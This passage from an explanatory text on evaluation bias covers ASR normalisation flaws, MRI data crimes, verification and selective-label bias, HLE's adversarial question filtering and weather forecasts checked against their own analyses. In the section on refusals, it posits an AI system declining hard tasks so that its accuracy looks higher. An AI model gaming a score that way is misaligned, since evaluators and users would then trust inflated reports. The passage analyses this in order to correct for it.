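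This lowers WER in two ways. First, different words become identical. The Hindi words दिन (*din*, "day") and दान (*dān*, "donation") both turn into the same two bare consonants, so confusing them no longer counts as an error. Second, broken words increase N, the number of reference words by which the evaluator divides the errors. The sentence यह एक उदाहरण है ("this is an example") goes from four words to five because the third splits in two. A single wrong consonant then adds 20 percentage points to WER instead of 25.

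Manohar and colleagues measured the effect on the small version of Whisper and on copies that other developers had trained further on each language. They scored the models' transcripts of a standard multilingual test set with and without normalisation. The table shows by how many percentage points normalisation lowered the word error rate (WER).

| Language | Original model | Further-trained model |
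|---|---|---|
| English | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Finnish | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Hindi | 21.9 | 10.7 |
| Tamil | 41.5 | 21.3 |
| Malayalam | 152.2 | 34.1 |

Malayalam's very large first figure comes from a model that barely worked in the language, with a raw WER of 287.4%. The further-trained models are a fairer comparison, and with them the reduction is still several times larger than in English or Finnish. Part of the reduction is legitimate, because normalisation also removes real differences in punctuation. The experiment doesn't separate the legitimate part from the false part, which would have required a normaliser that handled these scripts correctly. If punctuation accounts for about as much as it does in English, most of the Tamil and Malayalam reduction is false.

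The flaw spread because other developers adopted the code. According to Manohar and colleagues, Meta used it to evaluate its MMS and Seamless models, AssemblyAI used it for Conformer-1, and Hugging Face built it into a widely used software library.

Hugging Face also hosts the main public ranking, which Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Open ASR Leaderboard*. By March 2026 it covered 86 systems. For English, it applies one set of rules, close to Whisper's, to every transcript. Developers submit a script for running their model, and the organisers run it before publishing a score. The processing is therefore metric-supplied, and it needs to be because the leading scores are so close. The three best systems had average error rates of 5.42%, 5.47% and 5.52%. Normalising English text lowered the small Whisper model's error rate by about a hundred times the gap between first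 and second place, so even a slightly more generous rule for one entrant could reorder the leaders.

The missing vowels do not affect the leaderboard's multilingual ranking, which covers German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. However, *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) points out that this ranking and NVIDIA's multilingual evaluations both rely on Whisper's code, which performs only basic normalisation outside English. A German system that writes "zweiundzwanzig" where the reference has "22" can therefore be penalised for a correct transcription. Better rules are harder to write for some languages, such as Polish, where number words change their endings with the grammar of the sentence.

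Other evaluators use different normalisers. *OpenWER* (2026) compares Whisper's normaliser with the more conventional one in JiWER, a popular scoring library, across 52 languages. A published WER therefore needs the name of its normaliser, just as a BLEU score needs its settings.

### MRI scans made from finished pictures

In translation and speech, processing changes the reference and the output after the system has finished, whereas in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) research it can also make the system's task easier.

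An MRI scanner measures a grid of spatial frequencies called k-space. The centre of the grid describes the broad shapes in the image, and the outer parts describe fine detail. A mathematical operation, the inverse Fourier transform, turns the grid into an image. Measuring every point takes a long time, so researchers develop algorithms that reconstruct the image from only some of the points. An algorithm that uses one point in six has an acceleration factor of 6.

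The usual test starts with a complete grid. The researcher deletes most of the points, runs the algorithm on the rest, and compares the result with the image from the complete grid, so one file supplies both the input and the reference. Complete raw grids are scarce, but public databases hold many finished images. Some researchers download a finished image, apply the Fourier transform to get back to a grid, and treat the result as a raw scan. In *Implicit data crimes*, Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022) studied two kinds of hidden processing that make such a test too easy.

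**Zero padding.** Many commercial scanners surround the measured grid with zeros before computing the image, which makes the image larger and smoother. They then combine the signals from several receiver coils. When a researcher converts the finished image back into a grid, the real measurements are in the middle, but the grid looks complete because the coil combination has replaced the surrounding zeros with artificial values.

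The researcher next deletes points to simulate a fast scan. Most methods keep more points near the centre, because the centre matters most. Suppose the enlarged grid has 40,000 points and the real measurements fill the central 10,000. Keeping 17% of the grid leaves 6,800 points. If these were spread evenly, they would include 1,700 real measurements, which is also 17%. But if the method keeps 3,800 points in the centre, the algorithm receives 38% of the real data. The researcher reports an acceleration factor of 6, but the true figure is about 2.6.

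Those percentages match Shimron and colleagues' measurements with twofold padding (a common scanner default) and a strong preference for the centre. With a weaker preference, the algorithm received 24% of the real data. The reference also comes from the padded grid, so it contains no measured detail from the outer region, and the algorithm's score drops little when it fails to reconstruct any.

Some databases store images as JPEGs, which save space by discarding faint, fine detail, leaving a simpler and more regular image. Modern reconstruction algorithms fill in missing data by assuming that images are simple in this way, so compressed images are unusually well suited to them. Because the reference is the same compressed image, it also lacks the detail that JPEG removed, and the metric cannot detect the loss.

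### The size of the bias

To measure both effects, Shimron and colleagues processed raw knee scans in controlled ways. They tested three established types of algorithm: compressed sensing, dictionary learning and a neural network. They tuned and tested each one separately on every version of the data, as a researcher who had downloaded that version would. Their main metric was normalised root-mean-square error, which measures the typical pixel error relative to the image's scale.

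Twofold zero padding lowered the error by 26% to 42%, depending on the algorithm and the sampling method. Heavy JPEG compression lowered it by 15% to 67%. (The paper's abstract gives 48% as the maximum, but the error fell from 0.0091 to 0.0030 in one setting, compressed sensing at an acceleration factor of 2.) Even JPEG's default quality setting cut the neural network's error by 30% on one example, although the reconstruction looked much the same. At heavier settings, the reconstructions became visibly worse while their scores improved.

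Networks trained on processed scans performed up to 47% worse when run on unprocessed ones, as they would be in a hospital. Some fine details of the meniscus, cartilage that often tears, were barely visible.

Shimron and colleagues object to this bias because readers compare acceleration factors across papers as absolute numbers. A team using processed images might claim a factor of 10 when the real one was 2, and a more careful team using raw data would then struggle to publish an honest result. A common defence is that the bias does not matter when researchers only want to know which algorithm is best, since all of them use the same easy data. Shimron and colleagues accept that such comparisons are sometimes useful.

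The study's figures suggest a stronger reply, because the ranking can change. At an acceleration factor of 2, the neural network had a lower error than compressed sensing on uncompressed scans (0.0064 against 0.0091) but a higher error on heavily compressed scans (0.0036 against 0.0030). The second margin is small, and the study was not designed to rank algorithms. Still, identical data did not bias both methods equally, so the defence fails in at least this case.

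### Later evidence

Jonathan Tamir, who co-wrote that study, and two other colleagues later found a related problem. Clinical scanners often skip some measurements and calculate them from differences between the receiver coils, which is called parallel imaging. A database may then present the filled-in data as if every value had been measured. *Parallel Imaging Reconstruction in Public Datasets Biases Downstream Analysis* (Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir, 2024) simulated this on an artificial test object, a brain scan and brain slices from 300 people. Using filled-in data as the reference made the error unrealistically low in all three.

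In some settings the error was exactly zero, because the points the researchers kept for the test lined up with those the simulated scanner had measured. The algorithm then repeated the calculation that had produced the reference, so the metric compared something with itself, as in Chen's faulty τ-bench harness. In *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes* (Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir, 2025), the same team derived a limit on the error such a test can report, using only the two sampling patterns and the sensitivity of the coils. The limit shrinks as the patterns overlap more, though the team has tried it only on a small simulated object.

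*Death by Retrospective Undersampling* (Rajput, Weinmueller and colleagues, 2024), from a separate group in Erlangen, questions the deletion step itself. Deleting points from a finished scan is equivalent to skipping them in a real scan only if skipping them would have left the other measurements unchanged. In many types of scan it would not, because each measurement disturbs the magnetisation that the next one depends on. The group trained a neural network on simulated scans with points deleted afterwards. Its error was 0.0035 on test scans made the same way, but 0.0144, roughly four times as high, when the simulation skipped the points during the scan.

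Both lines of work support the broader warning that these tests make reconstruction algorithms look better than they are. Neither independently replicates the zero-padding or JPEG results, because the first shares an author with the original study and the second concerns a different mechanism.

Padding is easier to repair than JPEG compression. A researcher who has the padded raw grid can crop it to its original size, as *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024) recommends, but cropping cannot restore detail that JPEG has discarded. The review also advises using real, raw scans to test any model trained on synthetic ones.

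### When normalisation is safe

Scoring the raw text isn't neutral either. The transcripts in the Open ASR Leaderboard's data sets follow different conventions. Some include punctuation and hesitations, while others have had both removed. Without normalisation, the ranking would partly reward systems whose writing style happened to match the data. Normalisation is useful because it removes differences unrelated to the quality being measured.

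Scores are comparable only if evaluators apply the same rule to every system, but a shared rule can still erase real differences between systems. If one translation system correctly writes "The heron ate a newt" and another writes "The eagle ate a frog", masking rare words gives both a perfect score. Whisper's code likewise erased differences between Hindi vowels, even when evaluators applied it consistently.

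The evaluator should also fix the rule before seeing any results. A researcher who tried all three ordinary ways of processing Post's German-to-English references and reported the best would gain up to 1.8 points without improving the system. A reader would have no reason to object, because each of the three is defensible on its own.

Finally, someone has to check that the rule preserves meaning. A simple test is to apply it to pairs of words or sentences that differ in ways that matter and see whether they still differ. A Hindi speaker who tried the words for "day" and "donation" would have seen the problem at once, which is why Manohar and colleagues want native speakers and linguists to help write the rules. What counts as meaning also depends on the target quantity. An "um" can be left out of the minutes of a meeting, but a study of hesitation needs it. Srivastav and colleagues suggest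 that future rankings might treat word-for-word transcription as a separate task.

In medical imaging, this check needs a radiologist, because an average over millions of points barely changes when a small lesion is lost. Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* that erasing the trace of a small stroke (100 cubic millimetres) would change a brain scan's PSNR by only about 0.03 dB. Of the 263 studies they reviewed, only 18 recorded both a numerical quality score and a human reader's assessment of the same images. The true number may be higher, since they counted from titles, abstracts and database keywords.

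## What happens when the system influences which cases are scored?

Masking rare words or deleting vowels makes some verdicts wrong. But a system's score can also rise while every verdict stays correct, as happened when the spelling corrector's harness skipped low-confidence sentences. Diagnostic tests, lending algorithms and AI benchmarks have the same problem, often because nobody can observe the missing results rather than because anyone hid them.

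### How much filtering changes a score

Suppose an AI system would get 70 of 100 tasks right if it attempted them all. It declines 20 tasks, of which it would have got 4 right, so it gets 66 of the other 80 right. If the evaluator ignores the declined tasks, the score is 66/80 = 82.5%, which is 12.5 points too high.

A short formula gives the size of this error for any test. Let q be the quality of the system's result on a case, here 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For a declined task, q is the result the system would have produced. Let s be 1 if the evaluator scores the case and 0 otherwise. Write E for an average over all cases and P(s=1) for the share of cases scored. The average over the scored cases alone is

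E[q | s=1] = E[q · s] / P(s=1)

The covariance of q and s measures whether the scored cases tend to be the ones with good results:

Cov(q, s) = E[q · s] − E[q] · P(s=1)

Substituting the second equation into the first gives the bias:

E[q | s=1] − E[q] = Cov(q, s) / P(s=1)

In the example, the covariance is 0.66 − 0.70 · 0.80 = 0.10, and dividing by 0.80 gives 0.125, the 12.5 points.

If a server crashes at random, the covariance is close to zero and losing those cases has little effect on the score. When the system declines tasks it finds difficult, the covariance is positive and the score rises. A larger test does not correct this, because the number of cases does not appear in the formula. If the system behaved the same way on a million tasks, it would still score 82.5%, and the smaller margin of error would make the wrong figure look more trustworthy.

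An evaluator who never sees answers to the declined tasks can't calculate the covariance, but can still put bounds on the system's true score. That score is 66% if the system would have failed all 20 declined tasks, and 86% if it would have got them all right. The gap between the bounds always equals the share of cases that are missing. A rival that attempts everything and scores 90% is certainly better on these tasks, while a rival that scores 75% might be better or worse.

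The range shrinks as the evaluator obtains the missing results. If the evaluator makes the system attempt 10 of the declined tasks and it gets 2 right, the limits become 68% and 78%. *Hidden Tails* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the average loss in a system's worst cases, and ranks the missing outcomes by how much uncertainty each would remove relative to its cost.

### Refusals, time-outs and blank answers

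An AI system may return no answer because it refuses, runs out of time or crashes. The evaluator then needs a rule for scoring missing answers, and the choice of rule can decide which system scores highest. The table shows how the system above scores under four rules, both when it attempts every task and when it declines 20. Coverage is the share of tasks attempted.

| Rule for a missing answer | Attempts all 100 | Declines 20 |
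|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure | 70% | 66% |
| Exclude it | 70% | 82.5% |
| Report accuracy with coverage | 70% at 100% coverage | 82.5% at 80% coverage |
| Score it 0, and deduct a quarter of a point for each wrong answer | 62.5 points | 62.5 points |

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) counts missing answers as failures. The benchmark has 2,500 expert-written questions with short answers. The language model that marks them is told to record "None" if a response has no final answer and to mark anything that doesn't match the reference as incorrect.

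Giving unanswered cases zero points suits a product whose users need an answer every time. It also keeps the number of scored cases fixed, as in medical trials that analyze every patient in the group to which they were assigned. But it rewards guessing. On a multiple-choice question with five options, a blind guess earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

HLE partly makes up for this by asking each model how confident it is, from 0% to 100%, and publishing a calibration error, which measures how far stated confidence is from actual accuracy. The error was at least 73% for all eight models in the paper's main results, so they were often confidently wrong. But the marking instructions say to record a confidence of 100 when a response gives none, so a plain refusal enters the data as a wrong answer given with complete certainty unless a later step removes it.

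Excluding missing answers from the score rewards a system for declining doubtful cases. Exclusion is reasonable when the cause has nothing to do with the system or the task, such as a power cut. Time-outs rarely meet this condition, because long tasks are often hard. If two systems receive the same tasks and one has many more missing results, the imbalance (a sample ratio mismatch) is a warning that the comparison may be biased.

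Reporting accuracy with coverage is transparent, but it doesn't rank two systems when one is more accurate and the other attempts more tasks. One solution is to compare them at equal coverage. The evaluator takes the system that attempted all 100 tasks, keeps the 80 answers in which it was most confident, and checks whether more than 66 are right, which is the other system's score. HLE's confidence figures would allow this. Only their order matters, so a model that overstates its confidence by the same amount on every answer isn't penalized.

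The deduction in the last row removes the gain from blind guessing with five options. The two versions tie because the system would have got 4 of the 20 declined tasks right, which is the rate at which guessing breaks even. With a deduction of c points for a wrong answer, a system should decline whenever its chance of being right is below c/(1 + c). For a medical assistant, a deduction of 4 points might be justified, and answering would then be worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 80%. Setting c means judging how much harm a wrong answer does, and a benchmark that counts blanks as failures implicitly sets it to zero.

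### Diagnostic tests that decide who gets checked

In medicine, a test's result often determines which patients receive the more reliable examination used as its reference. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* uses the example of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) testing. Doctors recommend a biopsy only if a man's PSA level exceeds a threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, so they learn little about cancer in men below it. Researchers call the resulting error verification bias.

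Suppose 1,000 people take a test and 100 of them are ill. The test flags 80% of the ill people (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the healthy people (its specificity). Doctors check everyone who tests positive but only a random tenth of those who test negative.

| Test result | Ill | Healthy | Ill and checked | Healthy and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| Negative | 20 | 810 | 2 | 81 |

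A researcher who counts only the people checked finds 82 ill people, 80 of whom tested positive, and reports a sensitivity of 80/82 = 97.6%. Of the 171 healthy people checked, 81 tested negative, so the specificity appears to be 47.4%. These figures wrongly suggest that the test misses almost no one who is ill and raises false alarms for more than half of healthy people.

The errors go in opposite directions because the covariance in the filtering formula has a different sign for ill and healthy people. Among ill people, the correct result is positive and guarantees a check, so correct results are overrepresented among the checked cases and the covariance is positive. Among healthy people, the correct result is negative and usually prevents a check, so the covariance is negative.

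Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. It relies on the fact that the people checked can be representative of everyone with the same test result, even if they are not representative of all patients. Let T be the test result, D+ mean that a person is ill, and V = 1 mean that doctors checked. Then

P(T+ | D+) = P(T+) · P(D+ | T+, V=1) / [P(T+) · P(D+ | T+, V=1) + P(T−) · P(D+ | T−, V=1)]

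In the example, 2 of the 83 negatives checked were ill. At that rate, 20 of all 830 negatives would be ill. The 170 positives include another 80 ill people, so the corrected sensitivity is 80/(80 + 20) = 80%. The other 810 negatives and 90 positives are healthy, so the corrected specificity is 810/(810 + 90) = 90%.

The correction assumes that, among people with the same test result, being checked is unrelated to being ill. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, which applies the method to breast cancer, also accounts for other recorded information, such as imaging and clinical findings. Illness may then influence who gets checked, but only through the test result and that recorded information.

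The correction can make the estimate worse if doctors use unrecorded information to choose which patients to check. Suppose they choose 83 negatives based on worrying symptoms, so that 8 are ill instead of 2. The corrected estimate is then 80 ill people among all the negatives, which gives a sensitivity of 80/160 = 50%. The uncorrected figure from the same data would be 80/88, or about 91%, which is closer to the true 80%.

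Even when the assumption holds, the result may depend on very few people. In the original example, a random check that found 1 ill person among the negatives would give a sensitivity of 89%, and one that found 3 would give 73%. About one check in eight would find none and give 100%. The paper on PSA testing reports simulations of such corrections, and its title describes them as inadequate when there are few false negatives (ill people whom the test misses). This is a problem because a good test produces few false negatives.

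Studying several tests at once leaves fewer patients for each combination of results. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends the correction to three screening tests, in a prostate study where any of them could lead to further examination. Three tests with two results each have eight possible combinations, and the method needs checked patients for each combination that occurs. If doctors check no negatives, the method has no data for estimating how many of them are ill. In the example, anywhere from none to all of the 830 negatives could then be ill, so the sensitivity could be anywhere from 9% to 100%.

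### Outcomes that never happen

A doctor could in principle check more of the negatives, but when a bank refuses a loan, nobody can find out whether the applicant would have repaid it. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes facing this problem as a graduate student advising a company on using machine learning for small loans. When the algorithm would have refused someone whom a loan officer had approved, the repayment record showed which was right. There was no such record for applicants the officer had refused, so the data could test the algorithm only where it was stricter than the loan officers.

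This is called the selective labels problem, a label being the recorded outcome for a case. It also affects what a model learns. According to De-Arteaga (2018), a model trained on such records estimates how likely an outcome is for a person whom a human decision-maker had already selected, rather than for any given person. In lending, the model estimates the risk of default among applicants whom an officer trusted enough to approve.

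The problem gets worse once the algorithm makes the decisions itself, because only the applicants it approves have a repayment outcome to record. Its wrong approvals therefore count as errors, while its wrong refusals go undetected. A lender that approved only its ten safest applicants might report a perfect repayment record, even if it had refused hundreds of people who would have repaid.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) proposes one way to handle the missing outcomes. Its main example is bail. If a judge doesn't release a defendant, the court never learns whether that person would have returned for trial. The paper's method, called contraction, relies on some judges being more lenient than others.

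Suppose a lenient judge hears 100 cases and releases 90 defendants, of whom 18 fail to return. A stricter judge hears 100 similar cases and releases 70, of whom 12 fail to return. The model ranks the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk, and the evaluator removes the riskiest 20, as if the model had detained them. If 9 of those 20 failed to return, 9 failures remain among the other 70. The model's rate is then 9 failures per 100 cases, against 12 for the stricter judge at the same release rate. The calculation uses only observed outcomes, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess whether a detained defendant would have returned.

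The comparison is fair only if the two judges receive similar cases, which random assignment would ensure. It also can't assess a model that releases more than 90% of defendants, because no judge was that lenient. The lenient judge's ten detainees stay detained in the comparison, although the model might have released some of them. The more the model disagrees with that judge about whom to detain, the less the result reflects the model's decisions.

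The same researchers, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, applied machine learning to bail on a large scale in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They simulated a policy that followed an algorithm's risk predictions and found that it could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. They also addressed the objection that judges may care about more than the outcome the algorithm predicts, finding that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the policy could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

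These gains are simulated, and they depend on how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which nobody observed. A policy that cuts jailing by 41.9% releases many defendants whom judges had jailed, and one that keeps the jailing rate constant but jails different people also releases some of them. The researchers dealt with this partly by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. But judges can see things in court that the records omit. If they use this information to jail the riskier of two defendants with identical records, predicting the jailed defendant's behaviour from the released defendant's will understate the risk.

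The method in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an exact answer under two conditions. Among people with the same recorded details, the decision must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of person must have some chance of each decision. The first condition is Begg and Greenes's assumption in a new setting, and the second fails if judges always jail people accused of a certain crime. Without these conditions, the method gives only a range for some measures.

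### What a randomised trial can recover

D'Amour's article explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that needs weaker assumptions. They consider a trial that randomly assigns cases to people working alone or to people advised by an AI system. In a lending trial with 1,000 applicants in each group, the results might be as follows, where G is the unknown number in each group who would repay a loan.

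| | Officers alone | Officers with AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 650 |
| Approved and defaulted | 60 | 62 |
| Approved and repaid | 540 | 588 |
| Refused but would have repaid | G − 540 | G − 588 |

Nobody knows G, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups, apart from chance, so it cancels out when the evaluator subtracts one column from the other. AI advice led to 2 more defaults and 48 fewer wrongful refusals, whatever the value of G. If a default counts as a loss of 1 and a wrongful refusal as a loss of ℓ, the advice is worthwhile when 48ℓ > 2, or ℓ is above about 0.04.

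The trial measures the exact difference between the two groups' numbers of wrongful refusals, but not either group's total. This assumes that a loan's outcome depends only on whether the applicant gets it, not on who or what made the decision, and that one applicant's loan doesn't affect another's.

The method can't do the same for the AI system acting alone, since nobody carried out its decisions. Suppose it would approve 100 applicants from the first group whom officers refused. Each of them would either default, which costs 1, or repay, which saves ℓ. The average cost per applicant in the group is therefore uncertain by

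(1 + ℓ) · P(officers refuse, AI approves) = (1 + ℓ) · 0.1

This is the earlier range of 66% to 86% with costs included, and it depends only on how often the AI system would approve someone whom people refused. D'Amour notes that using both groups narrows the range. Among the borrowers the AI system would approve, the evaluator counts those who repaid in whichever group reveals more of them, then separately does the same for those who defaulted. Lakkaraju and colleagues had suggested a comparison with the most lenient group alone, which gives a wider range.

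In some settings a trial would be unethical. After a cardiac arrest, doctors may withdraw life support from patients they expect not to recover, and nobody then learns whether the prediction was right. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) scores a model in the usual way on patients whose outcome is certain, and uses experts' guesses about what would have happened to the others if life support had continued. The paper acknowledges that these guesses are imperfect. The experts may also share the beliefs that led doctors to stop treatment, so a model that agrees with the experts may not predict recovery well.

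### Test questions that models failed

In all these cases, the system affects which results the evaluator sees after the test has been given. It can also affect which questions enter the test. Many AI benchmarks have become too easy. Phan and colleagues report that leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge. To make Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) harder, they accepted only questions that current models failed.

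People who wrote questions for HLE first had to try them on several models. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong, but one model could get a multiple-choice question right, to allow for a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and expert reviewers and the organisers then chose from these. The table shows the scores that Phan and colleagues report for eight models, and which of those models were used in the filtering.

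| Model | Used to filter questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (text questions only) | No | 13.4% |

Phan and colleagues acknowledge that these scores are low partly by design. For a model used in the filter, the covariance in the formula is strongly negative because the test keeps questions the model got wrong and drops those it got right. If those four models never varied their answers, they would score zero on the exact-answer questions. They score slightly higher because their answers vary between attempts. Their scores therefore reflect how consistently they repeat their mistakes as well as how much they know. Phan and colleagues warn against treating small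 changes near zero as progress.

Keeping only the questions that one model failed biases comparisons against that model. For example, two models might each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Both get the same 40 right, each gets another 20 right that the other misses, and both miss the last 20. If the organisers keep only the 40 questions that the first model failed, it scores 0% and the equally good second model scores 50%. This filtering can also exaggerate progress over time, because a new model will outscore the models used in the filter even if it is no better.

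These eight scores can't show how large the filter's effect was on HLE. The two highest belong to models that weren't used in the filter, but so does the second lowest, and the models also differ in ability. To separate the filter's effect from differences in ability, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) changed only the filtering model in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*.

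The study used 18 language models and four existing tests. MNLI and SNLI test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and the other two are multiple-choice tests of common sense. For each filtering model, an algorithm trained simple classifiers on that model's internal representation of the questions. It then removed the questions that were easy for the classifiers and repeated the process on the rest.

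Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model, and stronger filtering models generally made them harder still. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. Guessing would score about 33%. The ranking also changed with the choice of filter. When a model was tested on questions filtered by a version of itself, it usually fell several places and never rose.

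Phang and colleagues acknowledge that random noise explains part of the instability. If the questions are so hard that all the models score near chance, their scores bunch together and a few lucky answers can reorder them. On the common-sense tests, where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher. But noise doesn't explain why models consistently did worse on questions filtered by a version of themselves.

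The study also examined two tests with questions that people had written to fool a particular model. One model scored well below chance on questions written against it. Only two of the 18 models were targets, so this is weaker evidence than the filtering experiment.

Keeping only the questions a model fails also raises the share with errors in the answer key, because a correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and a model answers 90% of the other 990 correctly. The filter keeps the model's 99 real failures and all 10 faulty questions, so the share of faulty questions rises from 1% to about 9%. Phang and colleagues found that human annotators had agreed less often on the questions the filter kept, and that stronger filters lowered agreement further. They could not tell whether these questions were mislabelled, ambiguous or just difficult.

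HLE's organisers had several safeguards against this, including expert review, a public search for errors and audits of 200 questions at a time. But they did not expect reviewers to verify a solution that would take more than five minutes to check. They ultimately estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, and with about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. Some disagreement is normal at the edge of a field, so these figures are not error rates.

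The case for filtering is that an easy test reveals little about how models differ. If one model scores 98% and another 99%, nearly every question gives the same result for both, and the few that differ may be faulty. Phang and colleagues accept that filtered tests can be useful for this reason. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filtering models' own scores to show how hard the test is. They also suggest filtering with several models at once, as HLE later did. This spreads the disadvantage across those models, but any model left out would still have an advantage over them, and the questions would still tend to be ones people disagree about.

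A gentler rule would drop only the questions that every filtering model gets right. Each of those models then loses the same number of correct answers, so their order cannot change. In the two-model example, this removes the 40 shared successes and leaves both models with 20 out of 60. The test is harder and still shows they are equal, but they score 33% instead of close to zero, which leaves less room to measure later improvement.

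## Can a reference be trusted if the system helped to shape it?

A score can mislead even when every case counts and the evaluator processes every reference the same way, because the references may repeat the system's own mistakes. Weather services often check a forecast against an estimate of the weather that their own model helped to produce. Translation companies often use references that translators made by correcting a system's draft. In both situations, the system may agree with the reference partly because both are wrong in the same way.

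### How shared errors lower the measured error

Let t be the true value in some case, such as the temperature at noon. The system's output is t + e, where e is its error, and the reference is t + u, where u is the reference error. The evaluator sees only the difference between the two, e − u. Its average square is

E[(e − u)²] = E[e²] + E[u²] − 2E[eu]

The evaluator wants to know E[e²], the system's true error. E[u²] is the reference's error, and E[eu] measures whether the system and the reference tend to be wrong in the same direction at the same time. If their errors average zero and are unrelated, E[eu] is zero and the reference adds the same amount, E[u²], to every system's measured error. Shared mistakes make E[eu] positive, which lowers the measured error.

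Suppose system A has an error variance of 4, system B has 3 and the reference has 1, so B is better. The table shows what the evaluator measures when all the errors are unrelated, and when A's errors have a correlation of 0.75 with the reference's.

| System | True error | Measured, unrelated errors | Measured, A shares errors with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 4 |

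The errors of A and the reference have standard deviations of 2 and 1, so E[eu] = 0.75 · 2 · 1 = 1.5, and A's measured error is 4 + 1 − 3 = 2. This is half its true error and makes A appear twice as good as B. Any correlation above 0.25 would make A appear better than B.

A less accurate reference can therefore be better for ranking systems. If its error variance were 9 but its errors were unrelated to either system's, A's measured error would be 13 and B's would be 12. Both figures are far too high, but B still ranks ahead. The evaluator would need more cases to be sure of such a small difference, but enough cases would eventually confirm it. More cases don't help with shared errors, because E[eu] doesn't depend on the size of the test. The evaluator also can't detect the problem from the measured error, since an accurate system could equally produce a result of 2.

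### Forecasts checked against their own analysis

A weather model needs a complete description of the atmosphere on a three-dimensional grid, but instruments measure it only in scattered places. A forecasting centre fills the gaps by taking a short-range forecast from its previous run, known as the background, and adjusting it towards the latest observations. The result, which meteorologists call an analysis, is the starting point for the next forecast. Because it covers the whole grid, it is also a convenient reference for checking earlier forecasts. Bowler, Cullen and Piccolo (2015), in *Verification against perturbed analyses and observations*, warn that checking forecasts this way is common but dangerous, particularly for short-range forecasts.

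The reason is clear from the calculation for a single temperature:

analysis = background + K · (observation − background)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the observation moves the result. Suppose the background and the thermometer have unrelated errors, each with a variance of 1. The best K is 0.5, which averages the two and gives an analysis with an error variance of 0.5. But half the background's error remains in the analysis, so E[eu] is 0.5. If the centre checks the background against the analysis, the measured error is 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5, half the true value. If it checks the background against the thermometer, the measured error is 1 + 1 = 2. An evaluator who knows the thermometer's error variance can subtract it to recover the true value, 1.

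A worse analysis can make the forecast look better still. With K = 0.1, the thermometer has little weight in the analysis, and the analysis's error variance rises to 0.82. If the background's true error stays at 1, its measured error falls to 0.02. A centre that used no observations would measure an error of zero, because its forecast and analysis would be identical.

This matters because centres adjust their systems to improve their scores. Bowler and colleagues tested the effect with the logistic map, a simple chaotic equation that stands in for the atmosphere and whose true state is known exactly. They varied the assumed size of the system's background errors. A smaller assumed error gives the observations less weight. The forecasts were most accurate with an assumed error of about 0.036, but they scored best against the system's own analysis at about 0.026. A developer who relied on that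 score would have given the observations too little weight and made the forecasts worse.

Bowler and colleagues propose a partial remedy, which is to check the forecast against one randomly chosen member of an ensemble of analyses instead of the average. Many centres produce such ensembles from slightly different inputs, and the differences between members indicate how uncertain the analysis is. In the thermometer example, this method adds the missing 0.5 back to the measured 0.5 and gives the true error, 1. The result is exact only if the analysis is the best possible one, the ensemble is large, its spread matches the real error, and the forecast is the one that went into the analysis. In the logistic-map test, the method would have selected a setting of about 0.03, which is closer to the best value but still too low.

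They then examined a month of real forecasts, up to three days ahead, from the Met Office, the UK's weather service. The forecasts were of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns. Errors were smaller against the Met Office's own analysis than against observations, except in the Southern Hemisphere beyond 60 hours. Part of that gap comes from observation error, which they assumed to be 9.4 metres. After they subtracted it, errors against observations were close to errors against the randomly chosen analyses for the first 36 hours outside the tropics, and errors against the ordinary analysis were still smaller than both.

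At longer ranges, both kinds of analysis gave larger errors than the corrected observations. This reversal follows from the formula. As the forecast range increases, the forecast's errors become less correlated with those in the later analysis, so E[eu] shrinks while E[u²] remains. Checking against an analysis therefore makes a forecast for tomorrow look better than it is, but can make one for later in the week look slightly worse. By then the forecast errors are usually much larger than the analysis errors, so the choice of reference matters less.

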